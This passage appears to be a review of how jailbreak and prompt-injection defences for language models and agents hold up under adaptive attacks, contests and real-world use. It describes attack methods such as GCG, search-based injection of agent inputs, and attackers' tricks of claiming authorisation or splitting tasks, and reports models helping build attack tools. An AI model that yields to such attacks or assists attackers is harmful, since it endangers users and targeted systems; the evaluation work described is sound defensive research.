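An attack is held out only if a defence's designers avoid using it during development. Kang and colleagues ask designers not to train on their six attacks, but the code has been public since 2019, and even a designer who complies can use the benchmark scores to choose between versions of a defence. Their own experiments are less exposed to this problem because they trained the networks themselves by a standard method. High scores reported for later defences on the same attacks deserve more suspicion.

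The benchmarks also run the same attacks on every network, so they do not replace adaptive attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues require defences to let attackers compute gradients, and MultiRobustBench excludes randomised defences and those with zero gradients. These rules remove the most obvious forms of gradient masking but not the kind that a network can learn during training. Kang and colleagues found that scores hardly changed when they used 50 attack steps instead of 200, which suggests that the attacks had converged, though not necessarily on the worst inputs. In the transfer study, they were not confident that their attack had found the most damaging elastic deformations, even with extra steps. Networks may therefore be even weaker against warping than the scores suggest.

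The conclusions are also limited because nearly all the attacks alter a whole digital image while trying to preserve what it shows. The benchmarks don't include adversarial stickers, fake eyeglasses or 3D-printed objects, which the transfer study describes as attacks that are hard even to specify mathematically. *Position* notes that most work on unforeseen attacks concerns changes too small to notice, although real attackers can make visible ones. It adds that researchers know little about which new attacks a given defence will resist.

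The computation required narrows the tests further. Kaufmann and colleagues built 19 attacks but used eight for the main score. Dai and colleagues tested only on CIFAR-10 because running all 180 attacks on larger networks and images would take a great deal of computation.

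## Re-tests of language-model defences

Researchers have trained language models against one attack algorithm and tested them on others, as they did with image classifiers. An early example is R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which Mazeika and colleagues introduced alongside HarmBench. It trains a model to keep refusing under greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that swaps tokens in the prompt.

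### R2D2 and its training attack

GCG looks for added text that makes the model likely to begin its reply with a chosen phrase, t, which signals that it will comply. Producing one such input for a model of R2D2's size takes about 20 minutes on one GPU, too long to start afresh in every round of training. Mazeika and colleagues therefore kept a pool of 180 attack inputs and went on improving them as the model changed. Each round had two steps:

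1. Take eight inputs from the pool and improve each with five GCG steps against the current model.
2. Adjust the model so that the phrase t becomes less likely and a refusal more likely.

For an attack input x, step 2 lowers the loss

−log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(refusal | x),

where p is the probability that the model gives to a reply. An additional term, computed on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful. To keep the pool varied, they reset a fifth of it every 50 rounds. The full 500 rounds took 128 GPU-hours. Producing 4,000 inputs from scratch, eight for each round, would have taken about 1,300.

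The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) on HarmBench's test behaviours. Zephyr 7B is an ordinary chat model built from the same base model as R2D2. In PAIR and TAP, a language model writes the attack and revises it after seeing the target's replies.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.4% | 6.3% | 31.9% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 66.5% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 75.6% | 17.2% | 0.0% |
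| PAIR | 59.1% | 47.8% | 9.4% |
| TAP | 67.8% | 61.9% | 9.1% |

R2D2 training cut GCG's success rate by more than nine-tenths and TAP's by less than a tenth. On requests without a supporting document or copyrighted text, GCG never succeeded, while TAP succeeded on 79%. R2D2 would rank well above Llama 2 if tested only with GCG, but far below it if tested only with TAP. Mazeika and colleagues pointed out that R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG and suggested training on several different attacks.

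GCG was run afresh on the finished model, so the low GCG score did not come from a static attack. The model had become fitted to the attack used in training. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the worst change to an image within a small limit fairly well, but the short strings that GCG produces are a tiny part of the text an attacker can write.

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on R2D2. The attack combined a hand-designed template, sometimes adapted to the target model, with a random search that used the model's output probabilities. Andriushchenko et al. found that different models were vulnerable to different templates, and they consider adapting the attack to the model crucial. GPT-4 judged the replies. It wrongly flags some harmless ones, but far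 too few to explain the difference between 6% and 100%.

### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025, published at USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Nasr and colleagues criticise designers for usually testing with a fixed set of old attack prompts, or with general algorithms such as GCG that are run with little compute and not adapted to the defence.

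The 12 defences work in four ways:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording optimised against a collection of attacks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are guardrail models, separate classifiers that screen text for attacks.
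- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while reading suspect text, and raises an alarm if it fails. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent still makes any of the same tool calls.

The study allows for white-box attackers and for two kinds of black-box attacker, who see either the model's output probabilities or only its replies.

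Every attack repeats a loop of proposing texts, scoring the results, keeping the best and revising them. Nasr and colleagues used GCG, a gradient attack, only on RPO, because they consider such attacks unreliable on text. For four defences they used reinforcement learning, which trains an attacker model on the scores of its own attempts. The attacker model had 32 sessions of five attempts for each sample and could read the description of the defence. For the defences tested on AgentDojo, a language model revised earlier attempts in a search of up to 800 queries per case. They also held a contest for human attackers.

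The table shows the results of the search on 80 AgentDojo cases. The static attack is the benchmark's own fixed text. The last column leaves out cases where the search failed.

| Model and defence | User tasks completed | Static ASR | Search ASR | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| with Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
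| with Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| with PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| with Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| with Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| with MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| with PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 57% | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B (trained from Llama 3.3) | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |

PIGuard held up best, but it roughly halved the number of user tasks the agent completed. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a static ASR of 2%, close to the 5% measured here. Their test was therefore reproducible, but it did not predict how often attacks found by search would succeed.

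The remaining four defences did no better. Against RPO, reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time and GCG 96%. The reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded in every case tested against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. When Data Sentinel was the defence, the hijacked model performed the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended one. Automated attacks sometimes scored higher by exploiting the scoring rule, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand.

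The reported static attack success rates (ASRs) for the two prompting defences against injection are as low as 1%, while the search ASRs are above 95%. The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, which had a static ASR of 5% on its own. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the static ASR only from 30% to 28%, so it did little there even against static attacks. On GPT-5 Mini, the static ASR was 0% with every defence and with none, so the static test could not distinguish between the defences.

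GPT-5 Mini also resisted the search better than the other models. The search succeeded on 75% of cases without a defence and on 47% to 81% with one. Nasr and colleagues expect that running several searches in parallel would raise these figures, but did not test this.

### The human contest

More than 500 people entered the contest, which had 40 challenges based on AgentDojo and $20,000 in prizes. Each entrant wrote text for the agent to read, watched its reasoning and tool calls, and could try again. The organisers hid the models' names and did not tell entrants about the defences. Together, entrants still beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

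Twenty-nine combinations of model and defence appeared in both the contest and the automated search. The search succeeded against 69% of them within 800 queries, and at least one contestant succeeded against each of the 29.

The contest cannot separate the effect of human skill from the effect of many independent attempts, so it does not show that a typical person beats the search. Up to about 500 people tried each scenario, while the search ran once on each, and its results varied a lot between runs. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Still, a defence that survives one automated search may fail against another attacker.

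### Limits of the comparison

Nasr and colleagues note that they assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to find out whether each defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. They also warn against comparing the figures for different defences, because they generally followed each designer's own test, and these tests ranged from harmful requests to making a model print a fixed phrase.

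The choice of defences also limits what the results show. The study covered well-known defences chosen to span a range of techniques, so 12 failures out of 12 do not give a failure rate for all defences. It left out defences that plan an agent's actions before the agent reads untrusted text, because the attack is bound to fail against these in most of the chosen cases.

Earlier in 2025, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar result for prompt injection. Its adaptive attacks bypassed all eight of the defences it tested for agents that call tools, with attack success rates consistently above 50%.

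### How large is the gap between static and adaptive tests?

Later studies found smaller differences. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven existing defences on AgentDojo with static attacks and six adaptive ones. For each type of attack, they took the highest attack success rate against each defence and averaged these rates across defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average was 21.7% under static attacks and 41.8% under adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

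The static attacks ran on 420 cases, but because adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, He and colleagues ran them on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable. Part of these gaps may therefore come from easier targets. The adaptive attacks may also have been weaker than those of Nasr and colleagues, since their success rates against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign reached at most 50%, well below the rates that Nasr and colleagues obtained.

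He and colleagues propose their own defence, which trains the model to check each action against the user's task. They report an ASR below 10% for every adaptive attack, or at most three successes in 40 cases.

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark that Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, has one language model attack another in 21 scenarios. The attacker reads the replies and changes its approach over 15 rounds, while the defending model treats each message as a new conversation. On the same cases, the attack success rate was between 0% and 1% counting only the first round, and between 8.3% and 19.0% counting all 15.

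Repetition alone could account for much of this rise. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 15 attempts would give an ASR of about 14%. A control in which the attacker makes 15 attempts without using the earlier replies would show how much adaptation adds. The distinction may matter little to a defender, since a real attacker can both repeat and adapt, but it matters for the claim that adaptive attacks are stronger than fixed ones.

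Results on the benchmark also depend heavily on the attacker model and the scenario. Three attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall ASRs, at 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario the attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and 7% against GPT-5.4. Defenders ranked very differently from one scenario to another, so an average over 21 scenarios is a poor guide to any particular use.

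### Layered defences

Developers often combine several defences, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, examined whether this hope is justified. If a given kind of prompt gets past one layer with probability p₁ and past another with probability p₂, the chance that it gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

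where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. Suppose that each layer lets through 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, the pair lets through 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, it lets through 5.5%.

The formula applies only when both layers receive the same prompt. An attacker who faces each layer separately writes a different prompt for each, so results from separate tests cannot be used in it. The formula also does not cover layers that change the prompt before passing it on, or an attacker who optimises against the whole stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore attacked the assembled stack as well as its parts.

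Their stack had seven layers around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that the model finds improbable;
- a filter for unusual tokens;
- a guardrail model;
- two probes that read the model's internal activations;
- a system prompt that encourages refusal;
- a voting method that runs several scrambled copies of the request and follows the majority.

The re-tests used the 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests of JailbreakBench and ran each attack three times. One attack was a genetic search that recombined sentences and tried about 720 candidates per request. In the other, an attacker model rewrote its own prompts and tried about 24 per request.

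| Defence | ASR, genetic search | ASR, attacker model | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Voting over scrambled copies | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guardrail model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Six layers, without the guardrail model | 57% | not tested | 82% |
| All seven layers | 2% | not tested | 83% |

In the genetic-search test, the guardrail model appears to provide almost all the protection. But it let through 58 of the attacker model's 300 attempts, compared with 67 when there was no defence. The attacker model did better against the guardrail than the genetic search did, with a thirtieth of the candidates, so a larger budget cannot explain the difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the guardrail model classified the genetic search's stock sentences as a jailbreak but often classified the attacker model's rewritten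 requests as harmless.

The likelihood filter is an even clearer example of a defence that suits one test. It blocked all 100 prompts with a precomputed GCG-style string but none of the 100 fluent prompts from the genetic search.

Separate tests of the six layers without the guardrail model overstated their combined protection. Multiplying their individual ASRs gives 14%, which is too low because it counts the model's own refusals six times. Counting the requests on which the attacker beat every layer separately gives a more careful estimate of 47%. The attack on the assembled stack succeeded on 57% of requests, only about seven points below the rate for the best single layer. On Llama 2 7B, which refuses more readily, the careful estimate was 1.3% and the measured rate was 6.3%.

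Much of the overlap in failures had little to do with the defences. Even without any defence, two independent runs of the genetic search succeeded on largely the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of layers had a correlation more than 0.026 above this, a difference far too small for the experiment to detect reliably. Differences in how easily the model answers each request accounted for about 71% of the correlation between layers other than the guardrail model.

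The full stack was also close to unusable. It refused 83 of the 100 harmless requests and 398 of 400 in a separate collection. The 83 included 23 that no layer had refused on its own, so testing the layers one at a time is not enough. Compared with the guardrail model alone, the other six layers lowered the ASR by about one point and more than tripled the refusals of harmless requests. A better-chosen stack might lower the ASR much more with fewer refusals. The study tested only single-turn jailbreaks on two small, old models, so it does not settle whether layering works in current products.

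### Attack budgets and practical risk

A defender can argue that attackers with unlimited budgets are rare, and that a defence which stops everyone else is worth having. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, calling filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, but they say a defence does not provide security in the cryptographic sense if attackers can break it with a day's work on a cluster of GPUs.

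The AgentDojo results depend less on a large query budget than the size of the budget suggests. On Gemini, the median successful search needed between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. By comparison, a standard GCG run makes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 in all.

The feedback available to the search was less realistic. It included the agent's response to each attempt and, in tests of filters, the filter's confidence score. Someone who plants instructions in an email normally cannot see how the recipient's assistant responds. An attacker could practise on their own copy of a commercial product, but this helps less if the victim's system is set up differently.

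A defence is also useful if it forces attackers to make more attempts, especially if the operator can block accounts after repeated failures. In the contest, 11.1% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. At those rates, an attacker would need an average of about nine attempts without MELON and 250 with it. PromptGuard gave no such benefit on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 9.3% of submissions succeeded without it and 23.8% with it. These figures are rough because each comparison uses a single pair of user task and attacker goal, and entrants put different amounts of effort into different challenges.

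Search therefore breaks MELON, but the defence is still useful because it lowers the success rate of each submission. The ASR of 89% under search is the right figure for someone protecting data that a determined attacker wants, while the drop in success per submission is more relevant to casual attacks. Reporting the ASR at several attack budgets would cover both cases. Any such estimate will soon be out of date, however, because AI agents can now devise attack algorithms as well as run them, as they did against the image defences in AutoAdvExBench.

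### Weak adaptive tests

Designers who test against an adaptive attack can still choose a weak one. JBShield's detector flags a jailbreak only when two signals in the model's internal activations are both strong. Its designers modified GCG to target these signals and reported an ASR of 0% on Llama 3 8B. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, redesigned the attack's objective in three stages, using the failures at each stage to improve the next. The final version averaged an ASR of 46.2% over five configurations of the detector and reached 53.4% in one of them. Against JBShield's other component, which tries to make the model refuse, it reached up to 30.7%.

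Derya and Sunar then built a new detector that compares 15 measurements from several layers and positions in the model with those of ordinary prompts. Their best attack on it, which used full knowledge of how it works, had an ASR of 7% and took 13 times as much computation. This is a substantial improvement over JBShield. But like JBShield's designers, they designed both the defence and the attack, so 7% is only a lower bound on the ASR another attacker might achieve.

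*APEX* (2026) describes a defence for agents that uses the user's request to decide which actions to allow, before the agent reads any untrusted text. Its designers tried an adaptive attack on AgentDojo, but left it out because it succeeded little more often than the benchmark's fixed attack and so added little pressure. Leaving it out was more informative than presenting another 0% as evidence of robustness, but APEX's reported 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo therefore rests on a fixed attack that succeeded only 17% of the time against an undefended agent.

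They do report an ASR of 0% under adaptive attacks on parts of five other benchmarks. On one of these, the adaptive attack raised the undefended agent's ASR from 41% to 86%, so it had some effect. But the attack budgets were small, with at most five rounds and no more than about ten candidates per attack, compared with up to 800 queries in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

One warning sign in the same tests is that the adaptive attack was less successful than the original against StackOne, a commercial filter used as a comparison, with an ASR of 12.3% rather than 23.1%. According to the APEX paper, StackOne rejected more of the adapted attempts, along with more legitimate work. An attacker who knew this would go back to the original attack, so StackOne's worst-case ASR on those cases is at least 23.1%. APEX's 0% may well survive stronger attacks, because it restricts what the agent can do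 and does not depend on recognising suspicious text, but a handful of attempts per case is too few to establish that.

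## New prompts, human attackers and systems in use

Newly written prompts, large groups of human attackers and records from systems in everyday use provide evidence about attacks that neither a defence's designers nor the researchers re-testing it chose. This evidence is less controlled than that from re-tests.

### Public and newly written prompts

Designers usually test guardrail models on public prompts, which the people who train the guardrails can also download. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guardrails on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The public prompts were harmful requests from JailbreakBench, jailbreaks collected online and harmless conversations. Most of the new prompts presented harmful requests as business, research or customer service.

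Qwen3Guard-8B, Alibaba's guardrail, had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. Young suggests that guardrails with large gaps had overfitted to public benchmarks, perhaps because they were trained on the test prompts, and recommends choosing guardrails by how well they generalise.

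One problem with this inference is that about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guardrail that called every prompt harmless would score 38% on the first pool and 7% on the second, a gap of more than 30 points, without any training. The paper reports each guardrail's accuracy on harmless prompts. The fifth column below uses that figure to make a rough correction, assuming it was the same in both pools.

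| Guardrail | Public prompts | New prompts | Gap in points | Estimated gap, harmful prompts only | Errors on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 61 | 9% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 46 | 8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 39 | 12% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 9 | 4% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 3 | 3% |
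| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 9 | 36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 2 | 34% |

The correction removes most of the gap for LlamaGuard-3-8B and slightly widens it for Qwen3Guard-8B. It also makes Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B look less impressive. That guardrail caught about half of the harmful prompts in either pool and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones, which is not much better than random guessing. Random guessing would also show no gap on harmful prompts, so a small gap is a poor reason to choose a guardrail.

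The prompts in the paper's table of sources add up to 1,545, but the paper gives the total as 1,445. The difference is probably the 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, which appear in that table but not in the breakdown by category. Leaving them out also reproduces the published overall accuracies, so the estimates above exclude them.

The small number of new prompts matters less for the largest gaps. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the new pool, so chance could explain the 6.5-point loss but not a loss of 57 points. This margin is calculated as if the new prompts were a random sample of attacks, but they came from a few styles that their writers expected to work.

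The new prompts may also be harder, or some of their labels may be wrong. Across all ten guardrails, the error rate on requests with a business framing was 96.8%. Prompts labelled harmful include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed and a plea for a late refund after a death in the family. A guardrail is arguably right to let these through. The labellers agreed closely with one another, but their idea of harm may differ from the one a given guardrail learned.

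Among the nine guardrails with published scores for both pools, Qwen3Guard-8B dropped from first place on the public prompts to fifth on the new ones. Difficulty alone does not easily explain this drop. The public prompts suited the model unusually well, perhaps because it was trained on them or on similar ones, or because its definition of harm matches the one used to label them. Young accepts that the results cannot prove contamination.

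### Separating leaked test data from difficulty

To measure leakage, an experiment has to change whether a guardrail has seen the test prompts while keeping their difficulty the same. One way would be to:

1. write a large pool of new prompts and label them;
2. split the pool at random into halves A and B, which are then equally difficult on average;
3. train two copies of a guardrail on the same data, except that one copy also trains on A;
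4. test both copies on both halves.

Suppose the copy that never saw A scores 40% on each half, while the copy that saw A scores 90% on A and 55% on B. The 15-point gain on B comes from learning what such prompts are like. The gain on A is 50 points, and the additional 35 come from having seen those exact prompts.

Outsiders who cannot retrain a guardrail could compare it with a reference guardrail whose developers finished it before the public prompts appeared:

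estimated leakage = (public − new, suspected guardrail) − (public − new, reference guardrail).

If the gaps were 57 and 50 points, leakage would account for at most about seven points, assuming the new prompts were harder by the same amount for both guardrails. It could account for less, because the suspected guardrail may have trained on similar prompts but not on the test prompts themselves.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, come closer to this design because they kept their test sets fixed while the training data changed. They followed a small guardrail at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, through six updates, each of which added training data for one new threat. Their measure is F1, which combines missed harmful prompts with false alarms:

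F1 = 2 × correct detections / (2 × correct detections + false alarms + misses).

| Threat | F1 before training on it | F1 in the first version trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6–24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0–71.3 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4–60.0 | 98.6 |
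| Role play | 84.1–87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 57.4–68.7 | 97.0 |

The test prompts did not change, so their difficulty cannot explain the jumps. Leakage is also unlikely, because Ming and colleagues kept the test prompts out of training. On a separate test set built from a published version of the mathematical attack, the final update raised F1 from 77.3 to 92.4. A guardrail can therefore do far worse on an unfamiliar kind of prompt than on a familiar one, even when no test data has leaked. The gap for Qwen3Guard-8B may have the same cause, although this experiment cannot rule out leakage for that model.

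In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) took 100 unsafe requests from a public collection and used three published attacks to change only their form. LlamaGuard-8B blocked 72% of the plain requests, 50% when they were inside a jailbreak template, 20% inside program code and 12% in an encoded form.

Different subjects or a different share of harmless prompts cannot explain these drops. But the rewriting made the requests both less familiar and harder to read, and the check does not separate the two effects. It also measured only whether the guardrail blocked a request, and some disguised requests might have failed anyway because the language model behind the guardrail could not interpret them.

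### Human testers in 2024

In 2024, designers mostly tested defences against automated attacks that sent a single message. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, commissioned experienced testers to hold whole conversations with four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Up to three testers could try each of 240 HarmBench behaviours, for up to 30 minutes per person. Both a human reviewer and GPT-4o had to confirm a success.

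On three of the defences, the human testers' attack success rate (ASR) was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined ASR of six automated attacks. On the fourth, CYGNET, the testers' ASR was 70.4%. CYGNET's designers had reported 0% for automated attacks under different conditions. The testers broke CYGNET more often than a related defence, although CYGNET had looked stronger in automated tests.

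Li and colleagues warn against treating these results as a direct comparison of human and automated attackers. The testers could send many messages, choose among three temperature settings and pass a behaviour to a colleague. The automated attacks were limited to one message and default settings, although two of them could use the model's internals. About 92% of the testers' successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the earlier threat model was too narrow, because it left out conversations, than that people are better attackers.

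The testers' figures are also lower bounds, because real attackers can work for longer than half an hour on the one request they care about. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average. The published data set contains 537 conversations, including some from a separate test on biosecurity questions. All of them are successful attacks, so researchers can use the set for test prompts but not to calculate a success rate.

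### Contests with prizes

Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for AI developers, has run public contests since September 2024, starting with one on jailbreaking chatbots. Its chief executive recalled that some open models were jailbroken within minutes, while those from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours but were usually jailbroken within about a day (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A 2025 contest covered agents, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how its entries were used in public benchmarks and leaderboards.

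*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the first in a series of prompt injection competitions, held in late 2025 with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants wrote text for an email, file or web page that an agent would read. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and not mention it in its final reply. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

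These rates depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants had 271,588 exchanges with the agents, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. The published figures count every exchange as an attempt, which gives an overall ASR of 3.2%. Counting only submissions raises it to 12.8%, because participants looked at the agent's response before deciding whether to submit.

A model can also have a low attack success rate per attempt and still fail completely in some scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios and broke 13 of the scenarios, or 35%. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 80% of them. The successes were concentrated in certain scenarios, which matters to anyone whose use resembles one of those.

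Contest averages mix attempts by experts and beginners. When Dziemian and colleagues re-ran a selection of successful attacks, the 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, though none of those models had an ASR above 8.5% in the contest itself. None of the selected attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so a fixed test made only from attacks on weak models would have given the strongest model a perfect score.

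Prizes can raise or lower the success rate. They attract skilled people, but they also reward reusing an attack that already works. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which covered 21 scenarios and nine models. In their contest, Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, which gave people a reason to resubmit the same attack with fewer words. Gray Swan hid the models' names and shuffled their order to spread effort more evenly, though participants could still choose where to spend their time. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers.

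Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because the rules helped the attackers. Participants saw the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger, and the organisers had asked for separate filters to be switched off. These conditions probably make the rates higher than they would be in everyday use. But the rates are averages over all participants, so the best attacker could exceed them under the same rules, as the re-run attacks show.

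The series continued with new scenarios, so the test does not consist only of old attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In October, according to Kahn, Gray Swan was running its largest contest yet, with $300,000 in prizes sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and planned to release new attack scenarios each week through 2 November.

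A falling success rate across these rounds would not necessarily mean that models had improved. Setting up attacks on agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The public platform also now offers only models with guardrails, whereas the 2025 contest had asked for guardrails to be turned off. To track progress, organisers would need to keep some models and scenarios the same from one round to the next.

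### A guardrail retrained in production

Tests before release cannot show how often a guardrail will face new kinds of threat. Sangfor deployed the first version of its guardrail on 30 March 2026. Ming and colleagues report that 15 new kinds of threat required updates between April and June. Their system looks for unusual clusters in the traffic and takes reports from customers and security staff. Once staff confirm a threat, the system generates training data and retrains the guardrail.

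The system dealt with 14 of the 15 threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over after the system had failed twice. An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. A new version normally had to reach an F1 of 95 on the new threat without losing more than five points on any earlier one.

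The figure of 14 out of 15 is a repair rate for threats that the monitoring or the staff detected, so it excludes any that both missed. Ming and colleagues do not report what share of real attacks the guardrail stopped. The figure comes from the system's developers, some of whom work for Sangfor.

The paper describes six of the threats in detail. Three were ordinary-looking, undisguised requests about subjects that the guardrail had not learned to treat as harmful. AdaptiveGuard, which retrains when it detects unusual prompts, handled the disguised requests fairly well but scored an F1 of only 18.8 on misinformation about territorial sovereignty. It never retrained on these requests because its detector did not flag them as unusual. The six cases are a selection, so they do not establish how common undisguised threats are, but they show that a test made only of disguised requests can miss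 an important kind of failure.

### The cost of breaking released models

A defence can also fail against an attack that is already public. In May 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with downloadable weights, on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report that the model blocked every direct request, but that three attacks requiring no machine-learning expertise succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every domain.

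One of the three was a public jailbreak for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked every time without changes and took an attacker about 15 minutes. This result is a good reason to test models against old attacks, because a failure shows conclusively that the model is not robust, even though passing is only weak evidence that it is. The developer cannot patch copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

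FAR.AI later compared models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the toolkit used, which automatically recombines known jailbreak techniques. The estimated cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

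A price is easier to interpret than a success rate with no stated budget, but it still depends on the toolkit. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier attempts could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also deliberately kept some attacks out of the test. That makes it harder for developers to fit a defence to the leaderboard, but a model can pass while remaining weak against the attacks left out.

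### What attackers' own logs contain

Criminals who use AI tools sometimes leave their prompt logs where others can find them. In August 2026, Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* analysed a collection of these logs from computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had exposed the logs by accident and mostly used closed models.

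Most of the time, users claimed that they had permission or owned the system in question, and the model complied. Others described their work as a security competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay for reports of flaws. Some divided a project into harmless-looking parts or described it in neutral words. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks.

The models did sometimes refuse. One asked for proof of authorisation before testing a company's systems, and another declined to run an exploit against a live website. In one case, a model began to object to a tool for flooding websites with traffic only after building the basic version. One user whose requests were refused switched to a model without safety training, which complied.

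Cisco Talos concludes that guardrails gave little protection. The cases support this for the people in the logs, but they do not provide a success rate, because nobody knows how many similar requests the models refused. People who gave up after a refusal would have left little evidence. The sample also favours careless attackers, since careful ones are less likely to leave their logs exposed. Cisco Talos acknowledges that some of the users may have been legitimate security testers.

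### What this implies for elaborate tests

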